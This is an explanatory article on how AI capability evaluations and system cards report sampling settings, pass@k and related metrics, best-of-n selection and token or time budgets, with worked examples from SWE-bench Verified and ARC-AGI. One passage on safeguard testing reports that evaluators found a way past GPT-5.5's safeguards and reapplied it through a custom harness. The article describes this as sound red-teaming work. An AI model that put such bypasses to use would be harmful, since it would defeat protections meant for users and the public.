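# How AI capability evaluations report sampling, retries and prompt tuning in system cards and benchmark papers

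## What an evaluation score is made of, and where it is published

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. Developers and regulators use these scores to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025).

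A score describes a model under particular conditions. The same model will often score higher if the evaluator allows five tries instead of one, raises the time limit or spends a week improving the instructions. Scores appear mainly in system cards, which developers publish with a model to report capability and safety tests, and in benchmark papers, which are research papers that introduce a test set (a benchmark) and usually report the first scores on it.

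### One task, from prompt to score

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each comes from an issue (a reported problem) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. One task in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) concerns sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had found that the function kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" instead of returning the expression, and the model has to fix the library.

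An evaluation score starts from a prompt, the text that the evaluator supplies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, documents its procedure in *SWE-bench Verified*. Its prompt contains the issue, a description of the code repository, the available tools and the amount of text the model may use. It also includes an instruction to leave the existing tests alone. Without that instruction, a model might make a sensible change to the code, such as renaming a method, and fail because the grader uses the old name.

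A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. It produces them one at a time. At each step it computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random. This drawing is called sampling, and a setting called temperature (T) controls how adventurous it is:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

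Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with values 2 and 1. The first has a 73% chance of being drawn at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5, and its chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. Setting top_k to 20 keeps only the 20 most likely tokens, and setting top_p to 0.95 keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

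Evaluations have no standard sampling temperature. For GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists popular evaluation libraries with defaults of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. *Best Practice* (2026) warns that even a temperature of zero does not make results fully repeatable, because a provider's servers process requests in batches and this alone can change an output. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

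Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A user's table on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally do not let the caller set temperature. Evaluators instead set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons. OpenAI's values range from "none" to "max", though the available values vary by model. Anthropic has a similar setting that controls how many tokens its Claude models use on a request.

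A model by itself only produces text. To repair sympy, it needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is software that runs its commands and returns the output. The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory, control loop and retry rules around the model. Epoch AI's harness is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, then receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. On the kernS task, the model might reproduce the crash, find the faulty line, change it and run the example again.

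The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so token use grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Epoch AI therefore limits use to 2 million tokens of newly processed text and 20 million tokens reread from a stored copy. On the first turn after a model exceeds either limit, the harness submits the code as it stands. Epoch AI has seen models reach these limits only in odd cases, such as a model stuck in a loop. Epoch AI also runs the task in an isolated container without network access and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human programmers' fix.

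The grader is the procedure that decides whether the result counts. Here it is a set of automated tests in two groups. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after it; for kernS, the added test checks that the function returns the right expression for the reported input. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the rest of the library still works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model never sees the tests and that its solution must pass all of them. In other benchmarks, a few lines of code extract the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, and a second language model often judges open-ended ones.

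Graders also make mistakes. When OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. One test required the exact wording of a warning message that the issue had never mentioned. Patches that pass the tests may also not be good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of the projects review 296 AI-written patches by the standard they apply to contributors. For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them.

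An attempt is one pass through this procedure, from prompt to verdict, and a full run is a pass through every task in the benchmark. Evaluators differ in how many attempts they make. OpenAI ran each harness once for its 2024 results, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on agents for long tasks, reports the average of three attempts per task on a different benchmark, with a five-hour limit on each attempt.

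The percentage also depends on which tasks are counted. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500, because 16 do not run reliably on its machines. Leaving out those 16 could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if it solved all of the 484 and none of the 16. The likely effect is far smaller. Epoch AI calculates that the omission would move GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

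SWE-bench Verified is useful here as anatomy only. OpenAI has stopped using it, and Epoch AI now marks it "Flawed".

### Elicitation and its budget

In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, task environments and token limits, and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. Such work is called elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools, sampling, retries or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, lists techniques that include prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance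 as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks only that evaluators elicit capability to the level relevant to their question, which may not require the highest possible score. An evaluator interested in everyday reliability, for example, has little use for a setup that no ordinary user would build.

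All of this costs something. The elicitation budget is the total that an evaluator allows: attempts, tokens, time, money and staff effort. Only part of it is visible in a typical results table. A token limit is easy to print, while the days that engineers spent rewriting a prompt leave no trace unless somebody records them. A reader who wants to know how hard the evaluators tried needs to know about four groups of choices:

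- Samples and selection. How many answers did the model produce for each task, and which one did the evaluator count? An average over five attempts and the best of five attempts are different measurements.
- Resource limits, which include the token budget (the maximum text the model may read and write on one task), the time limit and the reasoning effort.
- Regeneration. After a first answer or run existed, did the evaluator allow another one and let the later one count? A server error may be an innocent reason for a rerun, but the rule for reruns still affects the score.
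- Tuning. How did the evaluators arrive at the prompt and the harness, and did they adjust them on the same tasks that they then used for the reported score?

Shared rules for reporting these choices hardly exist yet. When NIST, the United States standards agency, opened its consultation on the draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, it said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

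### System cards and benchmark papers

The system card descends from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the model card as a one- to two-page record of a model's intended uses and its measured performance across different conditions and groups of people.

Today's documents vary in what they cover and how they divide it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers capabilities first and then a wide range of safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) begins with safety measures and refers readers to a blog post for a description of the model. Saman Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* points out that Google split its reporting on Gemini 3 Pro between a model card, a safety report and a supplement on methods. Readers may therefore have to look beyond the card to find the conditions under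 which a score was obtained.

The readership is just as mixed, since a modern system card still has to serve all the readers Mitchell and colleagues had in mind: developers, customers, policymakers and people affected by a model. The company that sells the model also writes the card, and *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have a vested interest in favourable results. Which results are favourable depends on the test. A high coding score attracts customers, but a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities may oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. The same benchmark can be used to measure both commercial skills and risks. SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding skill, but OpenAI had helped create it to track risks from autonomous AI, because it was concerned that the original version understated what models could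 do.

A developer's interest in a good score is not evidence that it distorted the score. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond and Epoch AI measured a mean of 55% ± 3 points over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

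System cards do not pass through academic peer review. Outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research take part in some safety evaluations, but the forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that independent auditing should extend to all the benchmark scores that developers announce at release. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, by developers and outside evaluators, and rated from 0 to 2 how fully each described the circumstances of the evaluation. Descriptions of the procedure averaged 1.15, those of the evaluators' access and resources 0.35, and those of how evaluators were selected and paid 0.15. These ratings do not measure the quality of the tests. Developers also revise their cards. Anthropic, for example, corrected one Opus 4.6 score from 70.7% to 70.6% four days after starting the card's changelog.

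Benchmark authors, often academics, write instead for other researchers and want to show that their test measures something worth measuring and separates stronger models from weaker ones. A typical example is the original SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks that Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton University introduced in a 2024 paper, according to UW-Madison Data Science's *SWE-bench*. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) specifies each task with a written instruction, a software environment, a configuration file and a reference program or simulator for grading. The researchers designed the tasks so that a single subtask can take an agent from many minutes to hours.

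Low initial scores help a benchmark paper because they suggest that the test is hard and will stay informative for a while. Its authors therefore have less reason than a developer to search for the setup that suits each model best, and often less money to do so. Some benchmark papers go through peer review at a conference or journal, but many circulate as preprints before any referee has read them. Even referees who check the method carefully rarely rerun the models.

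### Three kinds of claim

The right setup depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) separates three kinds of claim and recommends a harness for each, along with a list of details to report.

An evaluator who claims capability under strong elicitation is claiming that a system can complete a certain type of task when the setup brings out its strongest credible performance. The evaluator should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is a lower bound on the system's capability.

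Evaluators use a controlled comparison to claim that one system outperforms another under a shared setup. They keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and run all systems in the same harness or in a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI gives METR's time-horizon measurements as an example. METR estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human needs for the task. It uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses across each batch of estimates, and when it changed its tasks and software, it retested models under the new setup.

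OpenAI's own testing shows why these two claims call for different setups. On simulated computer networks that test hacking skills, GPT-5.5 does better when the harness uses compaction, which preserves important information as a long session fills up. An evaluator who tests GPT-5.5 and a rival in a plain harness without compaction can fairly report which did better in that harness, but has probably understated what GPT-5.5 can do. If each system instead gets the harness that suits it best, the scores come closer to each system's real capability, but part of the difference between them may come from the harnesses. OpenAI recommends labelling such a result a system-to-system comparison.

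Epoch AI makes a similar distinction between using a standardised harness to compare models and using leading commercial products to assess the frontier. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants scoring to be the same for every model and allows variation only in how models produce their answers.

A shared harness can still favor some models. For coding tests, OpenAI suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a possible common harness. A tool may suit its developer's models better than a competitor's, and using it for every model would not remove that advantage.

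The last kind of claim is about safeguards, meaning the filters, monitors and other protections around a model. To test such a claim, the evaluator has to produce the strongest credible attack within a budget that matches the attacker in question. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a way past the safeguards and built a custom harness that reapplied it across a series of malicious requests. A weaker attack would have made the safeguards look better than they were, while an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger. Safeguards also complicate ordinary capability tests, because a model that refuses a task fails it even if it could have done it. The evaluator therefore has to report whether the safeguards were on.

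## How many answers are sampled, and which one counts

On a benchmark of 100 problems, a model might have a 90% chance of solving each of 40 problems on any one attempt, a 30% chance on another 40, and no chance on the remaining 20. With ten attempts at every problem, its expected score is 14% if all ten attempts must be correct, 48% if the evaluator averages over the attempts, and 79% if one correct attempt is enough.

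### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. In the example it is (40 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 48%. An evaluator can estimate it from one full run or, with less noise, by averaging over ten, so a pass@1 score may be based on thousands of attempts.

Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Let p be the model's chance of solving a particular problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the model fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so

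pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over all problems.

With ten attempts per problem, the model is almost certain to solve each of the 40 easier problems at least once, and it has a 97% chance of doing so for each of the 40 harder ones. Pass@10 is therefore about 79%. More attempts could not raise the score above 80%, because the model never solves the last 20 problems.

Pass^k is the share of problems that the model solves in all k attempts:

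pass^k = p^k, averaged over all problems.

The probability of ten successes in a row is 35% on an easier problem and practically zero on a harder one, so pass^10 is about 14%.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 73% | 24% |
| 10 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 80% | about 0% |

A reader cannot work out either column from pass@1 alone. A second model that solved each of the 100 problems with probability 0.48 would also have a pass@1 of 48%, but a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of less than 0.1%. Two models can therefore swap places in a ranking as k grows.

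Pass@k suits situations where someone can recognise a success. An attacker who tries ten exploits can usually see which one worked, and nine failures may do the attacker little harm. Pass^k suits a company that wants an agent to process refunds, because an agent that fails one time in ten would give one customer in ten the wrong amount.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar spread in a real model. They sampled 80 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss, at high reasoning effort, to each of 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. Overall, 45% of the answers were correct. The model answered 82% of the questions correctly at least once, but only 9% correctly all 80 times.

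High pass@k values on multiple-choice tests need careful interpretation because blind guessing can produce them. A model that guesses among four options has a 94% chance of choosing the right one at least once in ten attempts. Even with ten options, 80 blind guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Yet gpt-oss missed 650 of the SuperGPQA questions in all 80 attempts, so either the model was consistently wrong on those questions or the answer key was wrong.

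### Estimating pass@k from a limited sample

The evaluator does not know p and has to estimate it from n sampled answers to a problem, c of which are correct. The obvious method substitutes c/n for p, but the result, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is too low on average.

Estimating pass@2 as 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the fraction of sampled answers that are correct, can give results that are too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator samples two answers. A quarter of the time both are wrong and the estimate is 0%. Half the time one is right and the estimate is 75%, although the pair counts as a success under pass@2. A quarter of the time both are right and the estimate is 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%.

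Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI supplied the standard correction in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Imagine drawing k of the n sampled answers at random, without putting any back. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is the share of draws that contain at least one right answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

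In the tiny case, one right answer out of two now gives 100%, and the average estimate equals the true 75%. With 20 samples, 5 of them correct, and k = 10, there are 184,756 possible draws, of which 3,003 contain only wrong answers. The estimate is therefore 1 − 3,003/184,756, or 0.984, against 0.944 from the naive formula. If fewer than k of the samples are wrong, the estimate is 1, because every draw includes a correct answer. The evaluator repeats the calculation for each problem and averages the results.

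The two formulas differ most when n is close to k, and they converge as n grows. The same counting method estimates pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k). For 5 correct answers out of 20 and k = 2, this gives 10/190, or 5.3%, while squaring 5/20 gives 6.3%. Hariri and colleagues show that the pass@k and pass^k estimators are both special cases of one formula for the chance that at least t of k attempts succeed.

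The pass@k formulas assume that the attempts are independent and run under the same conditions. If the model learns that its first answer was wrong before it writes the second, the attempts are no longer independent. At a sampling temperature near zero, ten answers to a question may be almost identical, in which case pass@10 will hardly exceed pass@1. Pass@k also differs from the best score among k full runs, because it credits every problem that at least one attempt solves, even if no single run solves all of those problems.

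### Majority vote

To report pass@k, the evaluator needs the answer key to find the successes. In a majority vote, the evaluator samples k answers and submits the most common one, which can be chosen without the key. Many reports write the result as cons@k or maj@k. Hariri and colleagues prefer the term "plurality voting" because the winning answer may have fewer than half the votes.

On the 40 easier problems in the example, 90% of the votes are correct, so with many samples the right answer wins every time. On the 40 harder problems, the right answer gets 30% of the votes. It loses 70 to 30 if the model keeps making the same algebraic mistake, but wins if the wrong answers are scattered and none reaches 30%. A majority vote over many samples therefore scores between 40% and 80%.

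The lower end of that range is below pass@1. Single attempts solve an average of 36 easier problems and 12 harder ones. When the wrong answers agree, voting gains the 4 easier problems that single attempts miss but loses the 12 harder ones.

The score also depends on the number of votes. With only five votes per problem and ties broken at random, it would be about 46% if the wrong answers to each problem were all the same and about 62% if they were all different.

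Voting only works if software can detect when two answers are the same. This is easy for a competition problem whose answer is a whole number, but takes some care when one answer is "1/2" and another is "0.5". Voting is of little use for long programs, because two correct programs rarely match line by line. The evaluator also needs a rule for ties and for answers that the software cannot read.

### Best-of-n and its selectors

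In best-of-n, the evaluator samples n answers and submits the one a selector picks. The score depends on what information the selector can access, so the label "best-of-n" is not very informative unless the report names the selector.

A selector with the answer key picks a correct answer whenever one was sampled, so its best-of-n score equals pass@n, which is 79% for n = 10 in the example. Users cannot select answers this way on a new problem, because they do not have the key.

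Some selectors rely on a test or checker that the user would also have, such as a compiler, a project's existing tests or a program that verifies formal proofs. Suppose a test for the 100 problems accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, and the selector picks at random among the answers that pass. With many samples, the chance of submitting a correct answer rises from 90% to 95% on an easier problem and from 30% to 46% on a harder one, for a total score of about 56%. A user with the same test and number of samples could expect the same score. If the checker never makes a mistake, as a sound proof checker should not, the user can reach the full pass@n.

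A learned scoring model estimates how good each answer is. It may be a model developers trained for this purpose or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. Users can reproduce the result only if they have the same scorer and know its instructions. A scorer they build themselves might choose a different answer.

Best-of-n with a poor scorer can be less accurate than a majority vote over the same answers. *FEval-TTC* (Rumiantsev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, using 20 stored answers per question. For Mixtral 8x22B, an older model, majority vote scored 78.7% and best-of-20 scored 60.6%. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, both methods scored 87.0%. The paper does not name the scorer used for best-of-20, so readers cannot tell whether Mixtral's gap comes from a weak scorer or from its answers being hard to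 score in general.

### Anthropic's "high compute" scores of 2025

Anthropic disclosed a best-of-n procedure for several of its 2025 models. It launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 4*, gives two SWE-bench Verified scores for each model. Opus 4 scored 72.5% in the ordinary setup and 79.4% with "high compute", while Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%.

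The high-compute procedure had three steps:

1. The model made several parallel attempts at the same issue, each of which produced a patch. The post does not give the number of attempts.
2. Software ran the regression tests that were visible in the project and discarded every patch that broke them. Anthropic credits a similar method to Agentless, an earlier system, and notes that it used no information from the hidden tests.
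3. An internal scoring model chose one of the remaining patches, and this patch went to the grader.

Regression tests check that the rest of a library still works, so they can reject a patch that repairs the kernS function in sympy but breaks something else. They cannot show that the patch repairs kernS, because a patch that changed nothing would also pass. The scoring model therefore had to identify which of the remaining patches had fixed the problem.

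The selector used a checker and then a learned scorer, with no access to the hidden tests, so these scores are not pass@n. Users have the checker but not the scorer. They could have sampled answers and checked them, though without knowing how many attempts to sample, but they could not have reproduced the final selection.

Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*, a newsletter commentary, called the presentation arguably misleading because the scores came from a version that users could not access. The objection is fair if a customer takes 80.2% as the product's performance. The figure is still evidence of what Sonnet 4 could achieve inside a larger system, and Anthropic published the ordinary score and an outline of the procedure with it.

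Anthropic had already experimented with this kind of selection in February 2025. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, using a learned scoring model and the equivalent compute of 256 independent samples. The post plots majority vote, the scoring model and pass@n separately, and states that the deployed model did not offer parallel sampling. For SWE-bench Verified, the forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* describes much the same sequence of sampling, regression tests and scoring. However, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and used all 500 in later releases.

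Anthropic used the procedure again for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it launched on 29 September 2025 (Fortune, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, 2025). Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives an ordinary score of 77.2%, averaged over ten trials, and a high-compute score of 82.0%. Selection raised the score by 4.8 points, compared with 7.5 for Sonnet 4. The newer model may have left less room for improvement, or Anthropic may have changed the number of attempts or the scorer. The posts do not give enough detail to tell which.

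OpenHands, which develops a coding agent, did state the number of attempts for a similar procedure. Its *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports 60.6% with one attempt and 66.4% with five attempts and a scoring model that OpenHands trained. The extra 5.8 points therefore required about five times as much generation, plus the compute for scoring.

### How much selection recovers

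The value of a selector becomes clearer next to two other scores from the same answers. One is the average success rate of a single answer, which is also what a random pick would achieve. The other is pass@n, which only a perfect selector would reach. The share of the possible gain that a selector recovers is

(selected score − pass@1) / (pass@n − pass@1).

Hariri and colleagues tested 20 model configurations on 120 problems from four mathematics competitions and collected 80 answers per problem from each configuration, 192,000 in all. Every selection method chose from the same stored answers, so none could benefit from a luckier batch. For the median configuration, the share of problems with at least one correct answer (pass@k) rose from 56% with one attempt to 82% with 80, while the share with all 80 answers correct (pass^80) was 15%.

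The strongest configuration, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, had a pass@1 of 75.6% and a pass@80 of 91.7%. Majority vote over 80 answers scored 78.3%, a gain of about a sixth of the gap between those two figures. On a test of 120 problems, that is roughly three more correct answers than pass@1, and it requires generating 80 times as many answers.

Another selector chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log probability, a measure of how confidently the model had written it. With this selector, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 65.8% as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 80, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that scores well. Accuracy can fall for the same reason with any imperfect scorer.

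Hariri and colleagues also tried CompassVerifier, a learned model that reads each answer together with the reference solution. It reached 89.2%, close to the maximum, but they present this only as a diagnostic because a user would have no reference solution to give it. A learned selector that reads the reference solution should be grouped with methods that select answers using the answer key.

To test learned selection realistically, they gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B one problem and one answer at a time, without the reference solution, and asked it to rate the reasoning. The 186 problems came from five more recent competitions. When choosing among 80 of its own answers, the Qwen model selected a correct one for 86.6% of the problems, against a pass@80 of 94.6%. For answers by gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort, the figures were 75.8% and 91.9%. Across the four sets of answers, a correct answer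 was present but not selected for between 8% and 16% of the problems.

Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the judge scored the correct one higher about 87% of the time, though only 74% of the time when both were by Qwen3.6 itself. That is accurate enough to be useful for a single comparison, but when the judge selects from 80 candidates, any wrong answer it scores too highly can be chosen instead of a correct one.

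Programming results from 2026 show the same gap. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compares selectors on pools of 8 and 64 programs for competition problems. For one Qwen model on the LiveCodeBench v6 test, increasing the pool from 8 to 64 programs raised the score with perfect selection from 81.1% to 86.3%, but the score with Agentic Verifier, a selector from an earlier paper, rose only from 73.6% to 73.7%. For a larger Qwen model on OJBench, a harder test, the selected score rose more, from 45.9% to 48.6%, while the score with perfect selection rose from 55.6% to 62.1%. The paper's own selector, Arbiter, scored higher than the published selectors in every setting.

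*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model to choose among three patches for each SWE-bench Verified task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen patches solved 78.2% of the tasks, slightly more than the 76.8% solved by Opus 4.5, the best of the three models. If the judge had picked a correct patch whenever there was one, the score would have been 84.4%, which the paper reports as pass@3. Because the three attempts came from different models, this pass@3 does not measure the capability of any one of them.

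| Source | Candidates per task | Random pick | Selected | Perfect selection | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hariri and colleagues | 80 maths answers, majority vote | 75.6% | 78.3% | 91.7% | 17% |
| *Beyond the Verdict* | 8 programs, Agentic Verifier | 66.2% | 73.6% | 81.1% | 50% |
| *Beyond the Verdict* | 64 programs, Agentic Verifier | 66.2% | 73.7% | 86.3% | 37% |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier* | 3 patches, language model as judge | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

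The last column can't be used to rank the selectors, because the tasks, models and numbers of candidates differ. It is also approximate for the two LiveCodeBench rows, because the selector's scores come from the earlier paper, but the researchers generated new programs to calculate the ceiling. Even so, no selector in the table recovers more than half of the possible gain. A pass@n score shows that correct answers turn up among the samples, but users will probably get a lower score unless they can check answers reliably.

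### What a report has to state

Researchers use these labels in different ways, so readers can't tell from the label alone how a score was measured. *Beyond the Verdict* reports its results as pass@1, although a selector has chosen each program from a pool of up to 64. This is defensible because the system submits only one program, but it differs from averaging single attempts. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) samples 16 patches per task from one model and uses the label "Pass@16" with two selectors, reporting 22.6% for "Random Pass@16" and 51.4% for "Oracle Pass@16". In the usual sense of the terms, the random figure is pass@1 and only the oracle figure is pass@16.

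Reports need to describe compute with the same precision. A best-of-80 score requires generating all 80 answers and running a scorer to choose one. A scorer that rates answers one by one needs 80 calls per problem, but one that compares every pair needs 3,160. Two systems with the same n can therefore have very different elicitation budgets.

For every metric, the report has to give the set of tasks, the sampling settings and the uncertainty of the score. The other details depend on the metric:

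| Metric | Details that the reader needs |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | The number of attempts per task behind the average, and confirmation that no selector chose among several answers |
| pass@k | k, the number of samples n, the estimator, whether the attempts were independent, and whether one model made all of them |
| pass^k | k, n, the estimator, and whether every attempt began from the same fresh state |
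| Majority vote | The number of votes, the method for extracting and matching answers, and the rules for ties and unreadable answers |
| Best-of-n | n, the selector and all the information available to it, whether users can obtain the selector, the data used to tune it, its cost, and the rule for cases in which no candidate passes the check |

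## Limits on tokens, time and reasoning effort

A model can score on a task only if it finishes before its resources run out. Evaluators may limit the tokens per answer, the tokens over a whole task, the number of turns, the wall-clock time, the reasoning effort or the money spent. They often set several of these limits at once, and none can be converted exactly into another.

### Why the limits do not convert

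Two token limits may not be comparable, because evaluators differ in how they count cached tokens, the ones an agent rereads from a stored copy. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) limits each run to 10 hours and 5 million tokens, but counts an output token twice as much as a newly read one and a cached token one-tenth as much. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) allows 100 million tokens per task and counts cached tokens in full.

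Suppose an agent reads 1 million new tokens, rereads 8 million cached ones and writes 500,000. The full count is 9.5 million. If cached tokens count as a tenth and written tokens count double, the weighted count is 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8 million. The run would be well within a 5-million limit on the weighted count, but almost double the same limit on the full count.

Turn limits are even harder to convert into tokens, because the model rereads more text in later turns than in early ones. In *Proof of Time* (2026), raising the limit from 15 messages to 30 or 50 often made token use grow faster than the number of messages. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses its own runs to convert other evaluators' limits into tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, evaluators cap attempts at 50 to 250 turns. The paper estimates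 that 50 turns correspond to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, or 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, has time limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which the researchers convert to about 930,000 and 7.3 million tokens. The longest limit is about 20 times the shortest but converts to only about eight times as many tokens, perhaps because many attempts ended before the longer limit. These conversions hold only for the researchers' own models, harness and servers, since a faster server generates more tokens in the same time.

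Each developer decides how much reasoning its reasoning-effort settings stand for. To run every model at high effort, McFadyen and colleagues chose "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. They also allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call, separately from the budget for the whole task.

A model may also use less than its limit. PostTrainBench gives agents 10 hours to improve a small language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, according to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr), a post by researchers at METR. The researchers suspect that these agents could have scored higher, because longer runs tended to do better. A report that gives only the 10-hour limit would leave out how early the agents stopped.

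### o3 on ARC-AGI, December 2024

An early and widely discussed example of two budgets for one model comes from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles that require the solver to work out a new rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model at two compute levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 puzzles from its semi-private test set:

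| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost, all puzzles, at later prices | $2,680 | $456,000 |

Both columns average about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger budget went to more samples rather than longer ones. The larger run used about 170 times as many tokens but took only about ten times as long, presumably because many samples ran in parallel. ARC Prize does not report how the system arrived at an answer from 1,024 samples, so readers cannot tell which of the selection methods in the previous section, if any, produced the 87.5%.

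The reported costs are less stable than the token counts. On the day of the announcement, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gave a price of $6,677 for running the smaller setting on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize has since revised its prices, and its page now lists $66,772 for the same run. The page now gives $80 per million tokens as the basis for its prices. At that rate, the run's 111 million tokens would cost $8,880, which matches neither figure. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier revision.

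The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with a smaller compute budget per question. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that it scored 41% on the same semi-private set at low effort and 53% at medium. Both the model and the compute budget therefore differ between the preview's 87.5% and the released model's 53%. The preview had also been trained on part of the benchmark's public training set.

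At high effort, the released o3 often timed out or failed to respond. It returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were correct. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the model returned too few answers. The missing puzzles tended to be harder, so the 82% probably overstates what the model could do. On puzzles it solved at both medium and high effort, the model consistently used more tokens at high effort.

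### The cumulative success curve

The o3 test compared two budgets. In a study published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how scores changed over a continuous range of budgets. They covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, but tested only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on all seven.

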